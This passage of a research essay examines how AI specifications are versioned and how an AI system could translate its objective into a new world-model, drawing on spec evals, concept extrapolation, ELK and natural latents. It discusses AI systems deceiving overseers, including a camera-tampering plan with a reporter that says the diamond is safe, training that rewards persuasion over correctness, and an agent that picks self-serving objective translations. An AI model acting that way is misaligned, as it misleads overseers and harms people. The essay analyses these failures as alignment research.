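Other changes are harder to classify. Under one section of the Spec, "Control and communicate side effects", the model should avoid irreversible actions where it can and disclose them. In October 2026 OpenAI moved the section from the root level to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. Cimino's rule seems to allow this, because it lets editors change a concept's status and a level of authority looks like a status. But the principle may protect people less now that users can switch it off. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he reports that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, saw no functional change given what users could already do. A separate version number for each section, like those Fabry and colleagues propose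 for ontology terms, would at least alert readers to such a move.

A definition is unlikely to settle the meaning of ordinary words such as "harm" and "care". Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because Claude learned from so much human text. If Anthropic defined "harm" in an unusual way, all the other uses Claude had learned would still influence how it understood the word.

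A company may also want a term to cover different things over time. OpenAI asks its models to follow relevant social and professional norms, and those norms will change. The way of picking out the relevant norms should stay fixed, much as the function ρ stays fixed when a city builds another bridge.

### Links from retired passages to their successors

A link from a retired passage to its successor is useful if something still refers to the old passage. For the Model Spec, that could be a test prompt, an incident record or a developer's instructions to a model. Somebody also has to know how the two passages are related, which is difficult if editors have moved half a paragraph and rewritten the rest.

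The relation between the two versions is fairly clear for the Spec's list of where risks come from. The earlier list had misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The October list has failures originating with GPT, harmful instructions from users or developers, and manipulation by third parties. On Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI merged the first two old categories and split the third. If a company had filed its AI incidents under the old list, a program could move every "misaligned goals" record to "failures originating with GPT", losing some detail, but somebody would have to read each "harmful instructions" record to find out who gave the instruction. Mowshowitz would prefer four categories, which keep the old distinction and add the new one, so the company could still calculate all its old totals.

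Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes a rule for keeping such totals comparable. A language model would compress each exchange between a professional and an AI system into eight fields, including the task, the AI's conclusion and its stated reasons, so that institutions could look for patterns of bad advice. Because the categories in these fields would change over time, each record would carry the version number of the scheme that produced it.

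In one example, analysts categorize how AI systems that advise on loans justify their conclusions. They find that a common category, "appeal to credit risk data", mixes appeals to regulatory guidance with appeals to a lender's own assumptions, so they split it in two. They list the old category as the parent of both new ones, which lets them count records from before and after the split together under the parent. When they retire a category, they also note where its cases now belong.

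Recording the parent preserves the total, but it can't show which new category an old record belongs to. The total is also comparable only if the new categories together cover exactly what the old one did. The ICD's revisers often redrew several boundaries at once, which a single parent can't represent. Tempest-Walters has so far tried the scoring method on 19 rheumatology cases to see whether the scores were repeatable, but the lineage rule is untested.

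#### A disease that turns out to be two

An objective can need a different link from the records that use the same term. Suppose a health agency gives an AI system a budget of €10 million a year and the instruction "minimise cases of delta fever". The disease and all the numbers in this example are invented. About 1,000 people catch delta fever each year. Researchers then discover that it is two diseases:

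- Mosquitoes spread one of them, which affects 600 people a year and kills one in ten. Every million euros spent on bed nets prevents 50 cases.
- Dirty water spreads the other, which affects 400 people a year and kills one in a hundred. Every million spent on clean wells prevents 80 cases, so €5 million prevents them all.

SNOMED CT's links between retired and current concepts include ones that amount to "same as", "one or other" and "all together". Applied to the instruction, they would lead to different budgets:

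| Link | What the system would do | Spending | Cases prevented | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the mosquito disease | Replace the term and carry on without review | €10 million on nets | 500 | 50 |
| One or other | Find out which disease the agency meant | Nothing new until the agency answers | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer |
| All together | Count cases of both diseases | €5 million on wells, €5 million on nets | 650 | 29 |

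"Same as" is wrong because the old term also covered 400 people with the other disease. The system would report 100 remaining cases when 500 people were still falling ill.

"One or other" is the right link for the old patient records. Let D be the set of delta fever cases, M the mosquito cases and W the water cases. If x is an old case, then x belongs to D, so it belongs to M or to W, and somebody has to find out which. The instruction, however, is about the size of the whole set. If nobody has both diseases,

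|D| = |M| + |W|.

The "or" between two diseases in each record becomes a sum of their cases in the objective. If a program copied the link from the medical vocabulary into the instruction, the result would be an instruction to choose between the two diseases, when the agency wanted fewer cases of both.

"One or other" could still be right if the agency meant something narrower, for example if it wrote the instruction after an outbreak at one well. But waiting for an answer does harm here that it wouldn't do with an old record, because each month without a new plan allows about 54 cases that the "all together" plan would have prevented.

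"All together" keeps the old meaning of the instruction, and its plan prevents the most cases. It also prevents 21 fewer deaths than the plan based on the wrong link. The old instruction gave every case the same weight, but the agency hadn't known that some cases were ten times as deadly as others. It now has to choose a weight w for the water disease and minimise

|M| + w|W|.

A million euros reduces this sum by 50 if spent on nets and by 80w if spent on wells, so the system should fund nets first if w is below 0.625. An agency that cares only about deaths would set w at 0.1 and spend everything on nets. The value of w can't be derived from the link, which only describes how the old term relates to the new ones.

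### Recorded reasons

If the agency had recorded why it wanted fewer cases, choosing w would be easier. A reason such as "delta fever kills 64 people a year" would support a low weight for the water disease. If the reason was instead that sick people miss the harvest, equal weights might make sense, provided both diseases keep people in bed equally long.

The reason for a rule can also help editors see when the rule is no longer needed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some rules make up for the limits of earlier models. One advised them to show their work before answering a hard question that required calculation, which newer models learn to do in training. In August 2026, OpenAI removed guidance meant for these older models, and that guidance probably included similar rules. Without knowing the reason for such a rule, an editor could not tell whether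 it was safe to delete.

The practice of explaining revisions depends on reasons that are specific and that people accept. OpenAI described much of what it removed in October 2026 as style guidance. Mowshowitz says this included most of two sections, "Love humanity" and "Be curious", and objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Although he rejects OpenAI's reason, it was specific enough for him to dispute.

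In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic also commit to making disagreements public. Before any change to the constitution, it would consult both Amanda Askell, who is its main author, and the latest version of Claude Opus, and it would say so if it overrode either of them.

An AI system that knows the reason for an instruction might also rewrite the instruction on its own. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the October Spec says that a model should think about how people might respond to consequences they have overlooked, and may raise those consequences with them. It should not treat its prediction of their decision as one they have already made. OpenAI applies the same approach to its own instructions, including the Spec. A system that followed this would tell the agency that delta fever is two diseases, show it both budgets and let it choose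 w.

### Old cases, rerun on every revision

Software developers often keep a set of old test cases and rerun them whenever they change a program. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a similar set at OpenAI, with 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one, a developer has told a bot to reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The bot passes if it gives only one. Each test has a note on what counts as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, the note and the answer, then scores the answer from 1 to 7 five times. The answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

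An editor who adds a section on using context could rerun the haiku test with a model trained on the revised text. If the model now gave three haikus, the new section might have weakened the older rule about developers' instructions. The revision is meant to change other results. To tell intended changes from unintended ones, the editor has to list the expected changes before running the tests.

Guo and Wolfe expect the tests to change along with the Spec. This keeps them relevant, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare. Let s(M, T) be the share of the tests in collection T that model M passes. If M′ is a newer model and T′ a newer collection, the change in the score is

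s(M′, T′) − s(M, T) = [s(M′, T) − s(M, T)] + [s(M′, T′) − s(M′, T)].

The first bracket is the model's improvement on the old tests, and the second is the effect of changing the tests. For example, if the old model passed 80% of the old tests, and the new model passed 83% of the old tests and 88% of the new ones, only three of the eight points gained would come from the model. To calculate this, OpenAI would have to keep the old conversations, notes and Spec, because the grader reads all of them.

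A total score can also hide the failure of a single clause. Each clause has fewer than three tests on average, so if a revision made a model fail every test for a typical clause, its overall score would fall by only about 0.4 points.

Difficult cases are the most useful for detecting a change in meaning, because an easy case may have the same answer under both the old and new text. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that their current tests are simple, everyday requests. Mowshowitz similarly complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations favour the same answer, so the examples don't show what to do when considerations conflict.

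Old answers can also become wrong. A stored test that rewarded the lowest total of delta fever cases would penalize the plan that saves the most lives. Something like this may have happened in Tempest-Walters's trial, in which a language model scored treatment plans against published guidelines. A board of specialists averaged 1.95 out of 3 for support from evidence, on a scale starting at 1, and GPT-4 averaged 2.11. Tempest-Walters attributes the specialists' lower score partly to their brief explanations and partly to treatments whose supporting evidence was not in the guideline.

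### Does the text control the model?

All these practices maintain a written objective, but the trained model may pursue a different one. Database software enforces a constraint once an administrator adds it, but when OpenAI revises the Model Spec, models it has already released do not change until somebody retrains them or gives them new instructions.

OpenAI largely accepts this. It calls the Spec an interface rather than an implementation, writes it mainly for people, and usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. It gives four reasons why its models depart from the text. Training may lag behind a revision, may accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and behave differently in new situations. Editing the text doesn't fix this last problem, and tests may miss it if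 they resemble the training.

Models trained under different versions also run side by side. When OpenAI revised the Spec on 18 August 2026, its 2025 model o3 was still in ChatGPT. It was scheduled for removal eight days later, and developers could keep using it after that. Google's F1 servers shut themselves down if they fell more than one schema version behind, but no rule that strict limits how far an AI model may lag behind its specification.

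In Guo and Wolfe's tests of how closely models' behaviour matches the Spec, pass rates ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Part of the difference is because OpenAI revised the Spec after training the older models. The scores don't show whether the Spec caused the behaviour, since a model could learn to be polite or honest from other parts of its training.

Anthropic writes that the constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though it accepts that Claude might not always live up to the text. A developer could test such a claim by training two copies of a model, one on the old text and one on the revised text, and comparing them in situations both close to the training and unlike it. If the copies differed only in situations close to the training, the revision would have had a narrow effect.

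Such a comparison needs cases that the developer has not used in training, because training a model on them may raise its score without improving its behavior on other cases. OpenAI has published many of its test prompts, so it would be wise to keep others private.

A revision also has to displace what a model learned from the old text. Mowshowitz points out that the constitution, and people's discussion of it, will spread through later models' training data, and that nobody can cleanly filter it out. He welcomes this, because future versions of Claude will know if Anthropic changes the text. But a later model could also learn a retired passage from an old copy that doesn't mark it as retired. Clear dates and deprecation notices in the text itself would make that mistake less likely, since people often copy a passage without the page around it.

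Even if training is unreliable, versioning can help people find out what went wrong. Suppose a model takes part in a violent role-play with a 15-year-old. OpenAI added principles against this to the Spec on 18 December 2025. If it trained the model before then, an investigator should check whether the earlier text had a gap and whether OpenAI has since updated the model. If it trained the model on the new principles, the text was adequate and the training failed, so revising the wording again probably won't fix the problem. The investigator can tell these cases apart only if OpenAI has recorded which version of the Spec it used to train each model.

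## Can a system translate its own objective into a new world-model?

An agency that learns that delta fever is two diseases can decide how much each one matters. An AI system that replaces its world-model during a task may have nobody to ask, so it would have to translate its objective by itself.

Databases already have a method that looks suitable. After the Amsterdam administrator moved the bridges' clearances to a separate table, a view could still compute the old table from the new ones, and the old query for low bridges could run on the result. If d is the new data, V the view and Q the old query, the answer is

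Q(V(d)).

De Blanc values a new state y by translating it with a map φ and then applying the old utility function U:

U(φ(y)).

The two formulas have the same form. Q and U stay as written, while V and φ convert the new structure into the old one. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the same formula for reward functions in his *technical model refinement formalism*. If his map covers only some of the new situations, the formula gives a reward only for those. A view can have the same gap, since a bridge that nobody has measured is missing from the rebuilt table.

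If every new state has a counterpart in the old world-model, the translated objective gives every new state a value, but those values can still be a bad guide to action.

### Splits, missing things and uncertain maps

Suppose a hospital's AI system has €9,900 to buy as much alcohol as it can for hand rub. In its old world-model, alcohol is a single substance. The system then learns that there are two kinds, ethanol at €1 a litre and methanol at 99 cents (the prices are invented). Both map to the old "alcohol", so a litre of either counts equally towards its objective. The system buys 10,000 litres of methanol, which is poisonous, instead of 9,900 litres of ethanol.

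The answer 10,000 is correct for the old query "how many litres of alcohol do we have?", but using it to choose between outcomes causes a problem. If φ maps two new states to the same old one, the translated objective gives them the same value, so a one-cent saving is enough to determine which one the system brings about.

A different problem arises if the thing people valued turns out not to exist. If an objective counts happy ghosts, a correct map matches every new state to an old state with no happy ghosts, so every action scores zero and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. De Blanc's fitted maps may not give that result. Each new state gets probabilities over the old states that add up to 1, which leaves no way to record "no counterpart". Suppose the fitting leaves a probability of 0.001 that a cold attic contains a happy ghost, and zero for everything else. The agent will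 then devote itself to cooling attics, even though the probability is tiny, because multiplying all utilities by a thousand doesn't change which action is best. Fitting does leave a small probability like this in de Blanc's corridor, where the map from the old model to the new one gives old place 3 a probability of 0.001 of being the left end.

The corridor also shows what an uncertain map does to an objective. De Blanc's best map from the five new places to the four old ones splits the middle place between old places 2 and 3, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the second place instead of at the right end, so that the old utilities were 0, 1, 0 and 0. The translated utilities are

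0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0.

The number for the middle place comes from the fitting, and nobody ever preferred the place to that degree. The fitting doesn't determine a unique value either. Because the corridor is symmetric, the mirror image of de Blanc's map has exactly the same score, but it gives the middle place a different value, 0.496.

This small difference can change a decision. Suppose the agent is offered a coin toss that puts it in place 2 or place 4. The toss is worth 0.5, so the agent refuses it under one map and accepts it under the other. The agent also cannot find out whether the middle place "really is" old place 2, because the corridor has five places and no further measurement will show which of the four old places it should have been.

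### What a round trip would detect

A natural check is to translate the objective into the new model and back, and compare the result with the original, as the lens laws require for data. For the agent that wants the right end, the old utilities 0, 0, 0, 1 come back as 0, 0, 0.001, 1. For the agent that wants the second place, 0, 1, 0, 0 comes back as 0, 0.851, 0.142, 0. Both translations use the same map, so passing the test with one objective doesn't show that a map is safe for another.

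The result of a round-trip translation also depends on where it starts. If the hospital's system translates "alcohol" to ethanol and back to "alcohol", nothing seems to be lost. If it starts from methanol, it goes to "alcohol" and may return to ethanol, which reveals that "alcohol" covered both substances. A translation that starts with a happy ghost would end in a world without ghosts, so the test would also detect a missing referent.

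A round trip can't detect a consistent mistake. If φ swaps "lamp on" and "lamp off" and the reverse map swaps them back, both round trips end exactly where they started. The test also doesn't show which losses matter. It would flag a map that ignored the colour of the bottles just as it flags one that ignores the difference between ethanol and methanol.

### Why search makes mapping errors worse

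Suppose a migration script converts one row in 10,000 wrongly. Most totals will hardly change, and somebody may eventually correct the row. Now suppose an agent's map is wrong about one plan in 10,000, and makes each of those plans look better than any plan that really is good. If the errors are scattered at random and the agent compares n plans, the probability that it chooses a misjudged one is

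1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

This probability is 0.1% with 10 plans, 63% with 10,000 and over 99.99% with 100,000, although the map is equally accurate in all three cases. Errors in the other direction do less harm, because an agent that undervalues a good plan usually picks another.

Training can find real errors in a similar way, even though they aren't scattered at random. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that they were right, without making them right more often. Training increased the evaluators' approval, which was an imperfect stand-in for correctness.

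### Keeping several translations open

Armstrong's proposal, concept extrapolation, starts from the fact that an old concept may have more than one reasonable successor. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 18), he gives the example of temperature. One successor is the physicist's definition, the rate at which energy changes with entropy, and another is how hot or cold people feel. Someone who stores vaccines wants the first, while someone who asks for a warm room probably wants the second. Armstrong says that a reward "splinters" if it has no single natural translation in the new model. A system should then work out the candidate translations instead of silently adopting one.

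Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested this on a video game of that name. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right end" earned the same reward. The test levels had coins in random places. The agent with Armstrong's method, called ACE, went through these steps:

1. It explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward.
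2. It compared what it saw there with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training, and produced two candidate rewards.
3. A person looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the one with the coin.
4. The agent trained briefly on the new levels with the chosen reward.

The agents then played 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps to the right at random | 55.5% |
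| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, aiming for the average of the two candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after the person's choice | 71.7% |

Ordinary training barely beat random movement to the right. Some of ACE's advantage could come from its practice on the new levels, but its behaviour also changed as one would hope, with its agent turning back for the coin while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

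The experiment is an easy test of translation, because the coin looked the same in both sets of levels. Armstrong sees such cases as one end of a continuum, with changes of ontology at the other. ACE is also proprietary, so other researchers can't examine how it arrived at exactly two candidates. The number matters because the same data can often fit many more. In another of Armstrong's examples, a program learns to label pictures of one digit above another, where the two digits always match. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but every curve of every digit could also serve as a feature. Armstrong's answer is to use new, unlabelled pictures to show which features can vary separately, but this helps only if the system has seen them do so. A hospital system that had encountered only ethanol would have no reason to list methanol as a separate candidate.

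Aiming for the average of the candidate objectives works in CoinRun because an agent can collect the coin and then go to the right end. It works less well if the candidates conflict, as when a damp room feels warmer than its thermometer reads.

Armstrong says no theory shows that extrapolation has to work or has to fail, and that toy cases of both are easy to construct. It fails if there are too many options and a wrong choice would do too much harm. His favourite example of success is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. But the people who call this a success already hold the later values, and some of the people who wrote the phrase might have called it a mistake. His formal definition has a similar gap, since it requires a "natural" translation without saying what counts as natural.

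### When people can't judge the answer

The person who helped ACE could choose correctly because the picture showed the coin. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a harder case. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault with many sensors and machines. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan and searches for a plan whose predicted video people judge to be good. A thorough search may find plans that replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

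The system's world-model must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions such as "is the diamond still in the room?" They contrast two reporters that training might produce:

- A direct translator converts the AI's model into human terms. If the model records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports whether that is in the vault or in a robber's bag. This is a translation map like φ.
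- A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

Both reporters give the same answers as long as the people who supply the training answers are right. If those people make a mistake, the human simulator fits the training data better because it copies the mistake. After training, when the system finds a plan that fools the camera, the simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

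Researchers have proposed ways to make training favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues describe a counterexample to each of the first three below, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives one for the last:

| What training would discourage | Why this might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator has to contain a person's whole world-model | Translation gets more complex as the AI's model grows, and simulation doesn't |
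| Long computations | A translator can reuse what the AI has already worked out | Reading a huge model may take longer than simulating a person |
| Waiting for the predicted video | A translator only needs to know where the diamond is | Once a robber has rigged the camera, it is clear what people will believe, even before the theft |
| Answers that hardly vary | Honest answers should depend on details of the AI's model | A reporter can use those details as random numbers to pick a story that fits the video |

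Christiano and colleagues think limiting computation is the most promising approach, if someone can design training questions that make simulation computationally demanding enough. They look for worst cases, so their counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not that ordinary training would usually produce a simulator.

Another idea was to help people improve their own world-model until it predicts as well as the AI's, while "diamond" and "robber" keep their meanings. Christiano and colleagues call the obstacle ontology mismatch, meaning that the best model may have no parts that people can recognise as corresponding to these words. Unlike the ghosts, the diamond still exists, and a correct translation may exist too, but nobody knows how to identify it. They doubt that the mismatch will look like a scientific revolution, with the AI modelling the world as strings while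 people model it as atoms, and worry more about messy internal workings that fit no human idea of an abstraction. They were unsure whether matching the two models was 50% of the remaining problem or 5%.

### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when the user of an old model can be certain that a concept will have a counterpart in a new one, without knowing what the new one will be. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both models describe, such as two distant regions of a gas. Let Λ be a concept in the old model and Λ′ whatever the new model uses instead. The conditions are:

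- **Agreement:** both models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). The same holds for Λ′ in the new model.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A concept that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. If all three conditions hold, Λ is a function of Λ′, so anyone who knows Λ′ can calculate Λ. This is because X₁ and X₂ both reveal Λ, and any information they share must pass through Λ′, so Λ′ must contain Λ.

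Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. A new model could use X₁ itself as its Λ′, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. It could also use X₂, for the same reason. For Λ to be a function of Λ′ in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each determine Λ on their own.

Temperature meets the conditions approximately. You can measure the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from a small region of it, and once you know the temperature, the details of one region reveal almost nothing about a distant one. This makes de Blanc's example, an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, less hopeless than it looked. If the agent's quantum model makes the same predictions about the two regions as its old model and accounts for what they have in common, the temperature can be calculated from the quantum model's terms, even if they don't include atoms.

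Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, the uncertainty about Λ given Λ′ is at most

ε₁ + 2ε₂.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a biased coin. Someone tosses it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then tosses it another 1,000 times. Anyone who sees one batch can nearly always predict which side won the other, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where a pure guess would be one bit. Someone who knows the coin's exact bias can therefore predict the winning side with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

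But this is an average. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of being fair, for which the winning side is close to a guess. An agent that could choose its coins might choose those, so a translation that is reliable in situations that normally occur may be unreliable in situations the agent brings about.

Requiring the models to agree is also demanding, because people often replace a model when its predictions fail. The two corridors differ in how many steps separate the ends. The models need to agree only about the two chosen parts, but someone has to find parts that work, and Wentworth and Lorell note that a natural latent doesn't always exist. Much of what people value may not be a natural latent. For example, if neither of two separate sets of observations contains any trace of a friend who vanished ten years ago, you can't work out from either one whether the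 friend is happy.

Even when the theorem applies, it proves that a translation exists but doesn't provide one. It also doesn't cover splits, so the hospital's system could translate "alcohol" perfectly and still buy methanol.

### How well concepts match in real models

Researchers have begun to measure how similar the concepts of separately trained models are, a question theory can't settle. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that part of the evidence was an artifact of the measurements. On many common measures, two unrelated networks score as more similar simply because they are wider, or because researchers compared all their layers and reported the best match.

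To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one network's inputs so that they no longer corresponded to the other's, and measured the score that chance alone produced. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still agreed on which items were close neighbours, but not on how close they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret, because the measures of neighbours and of overall structure also differ in what they compare. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, likewise conclude that whether models converge depends on the criterion for agreement.

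Agreement about neighbours could help an agent find a lost concept, but might not be enough to carry over an amount. In the corridor, 0.503 and 0.496 are both consistent with the middle place lying between its neighbours.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of a replaced world-model. The study trained world-models to predict the results of actions in five simulated tasks, including finding a way through a maze and pushing a block. The models shared the same predictor design but used different vision networks to process images. During training, the models with transformer-based vision networks became more alike, while the one with ResNet, an older type of network, remained different from them. The ResNet model also succeeded at pushing the block only 26% of the time, compared with 90% for the best models.

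Li and colleagues then joined layers of one model to layers of another, with a small trained adapter between them. Several of the combined models could still plan well. This shows that one model can use another's representation of a task. The experiment doesn't test whether a particular thing somebody valued keeps its meaning, and each pair of models had learned the same small environment.

Other studies use sparse autoencoders to look at single concepts. These programs break a network's internal activity into a dictionary of features, many of which people can interpret. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries trained on different collections of text and found matches for 26% to 59% of the features. With principal component analysis, an older statistical method, at most 15% matched.

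An objective that depended on one of the other features would have no obvious counterpart. But the dictionaries themselves cause some of the mismatch. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes earlier findings that even identically trained dictionaries differ, and that a feature in a small dictionary can split into several in a larger one. A missing match may therefore mean that the network represents the concept in pieces.

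The features of different models match more closely when researchers design for it. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes adapters that convert the activity of several language models into a common form, and a single dictionary of features for all of them. When two models read the same text, they shared about 24 of their 32 most active features, even when one of the models was added after the dictionary was finished. The mismatch in the other eight would still matter if an objective depended on one of them.

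A match can also rest on very little evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to match terms from different ontologies, and one or two rare features usually account for most of the similarity. In two failures the paper examines, the wrong term shared its strongest feature with the term the program was trying to match.

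### Agents that revise their ontology under test

Chong and colleagues' system keeps an edit to a data agent's ontology only if the edit raises the agent's score on validation questions. When they removed this check and accepted every edit, average accuracy on investigations of company filings fell from 89.5% to 78.3%, below the 81.8% achieved with the unedited ontology.

They also restricted the system to one kind of edit at a time:

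| Edits allowed | Accuracy | Change from the unedited ontology |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | |
| Only the kinds of object and link that the ontology can contain | 73.1% | −8.7 points |
| Only the terms and facts in it | 78.2% | −3.6 points |
| Only the tools for reading it | 82.7% | +0.9 points |
| All three | 89.5% | +7.7 points |

Changing the kinds of object without updating the contents did the most harm, much like changing a database's schema without migrating the data. Chong and colleagues don't mention changing the check in these runs. If the check was in place, the harmful edits raised the score on the validation questions but made the agent worse on new ones.

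Different language models developed ontologies that overlapped only partly. No two models shared more than 62% of their combined terms, and two Claude models shared only 55%. Some of the differing terms may mean the same thing, but the ontologies didn't transfer well either. Every model scored at least 5.7 points lower when it used an ontology developed with another model.

The check works because no edit can alter the benchmark's answer key, but an agent that translates its own objective has no such key. If it compared translations by how well it could do under each, it would tend to favour whichever made its goal easiest to reach. The hospital's system could buy 10,000 litres if "alcohol" included methanol, but only 9,900 if it meant ethanol, so it would keep the translation that includes methanol, which would poison people.
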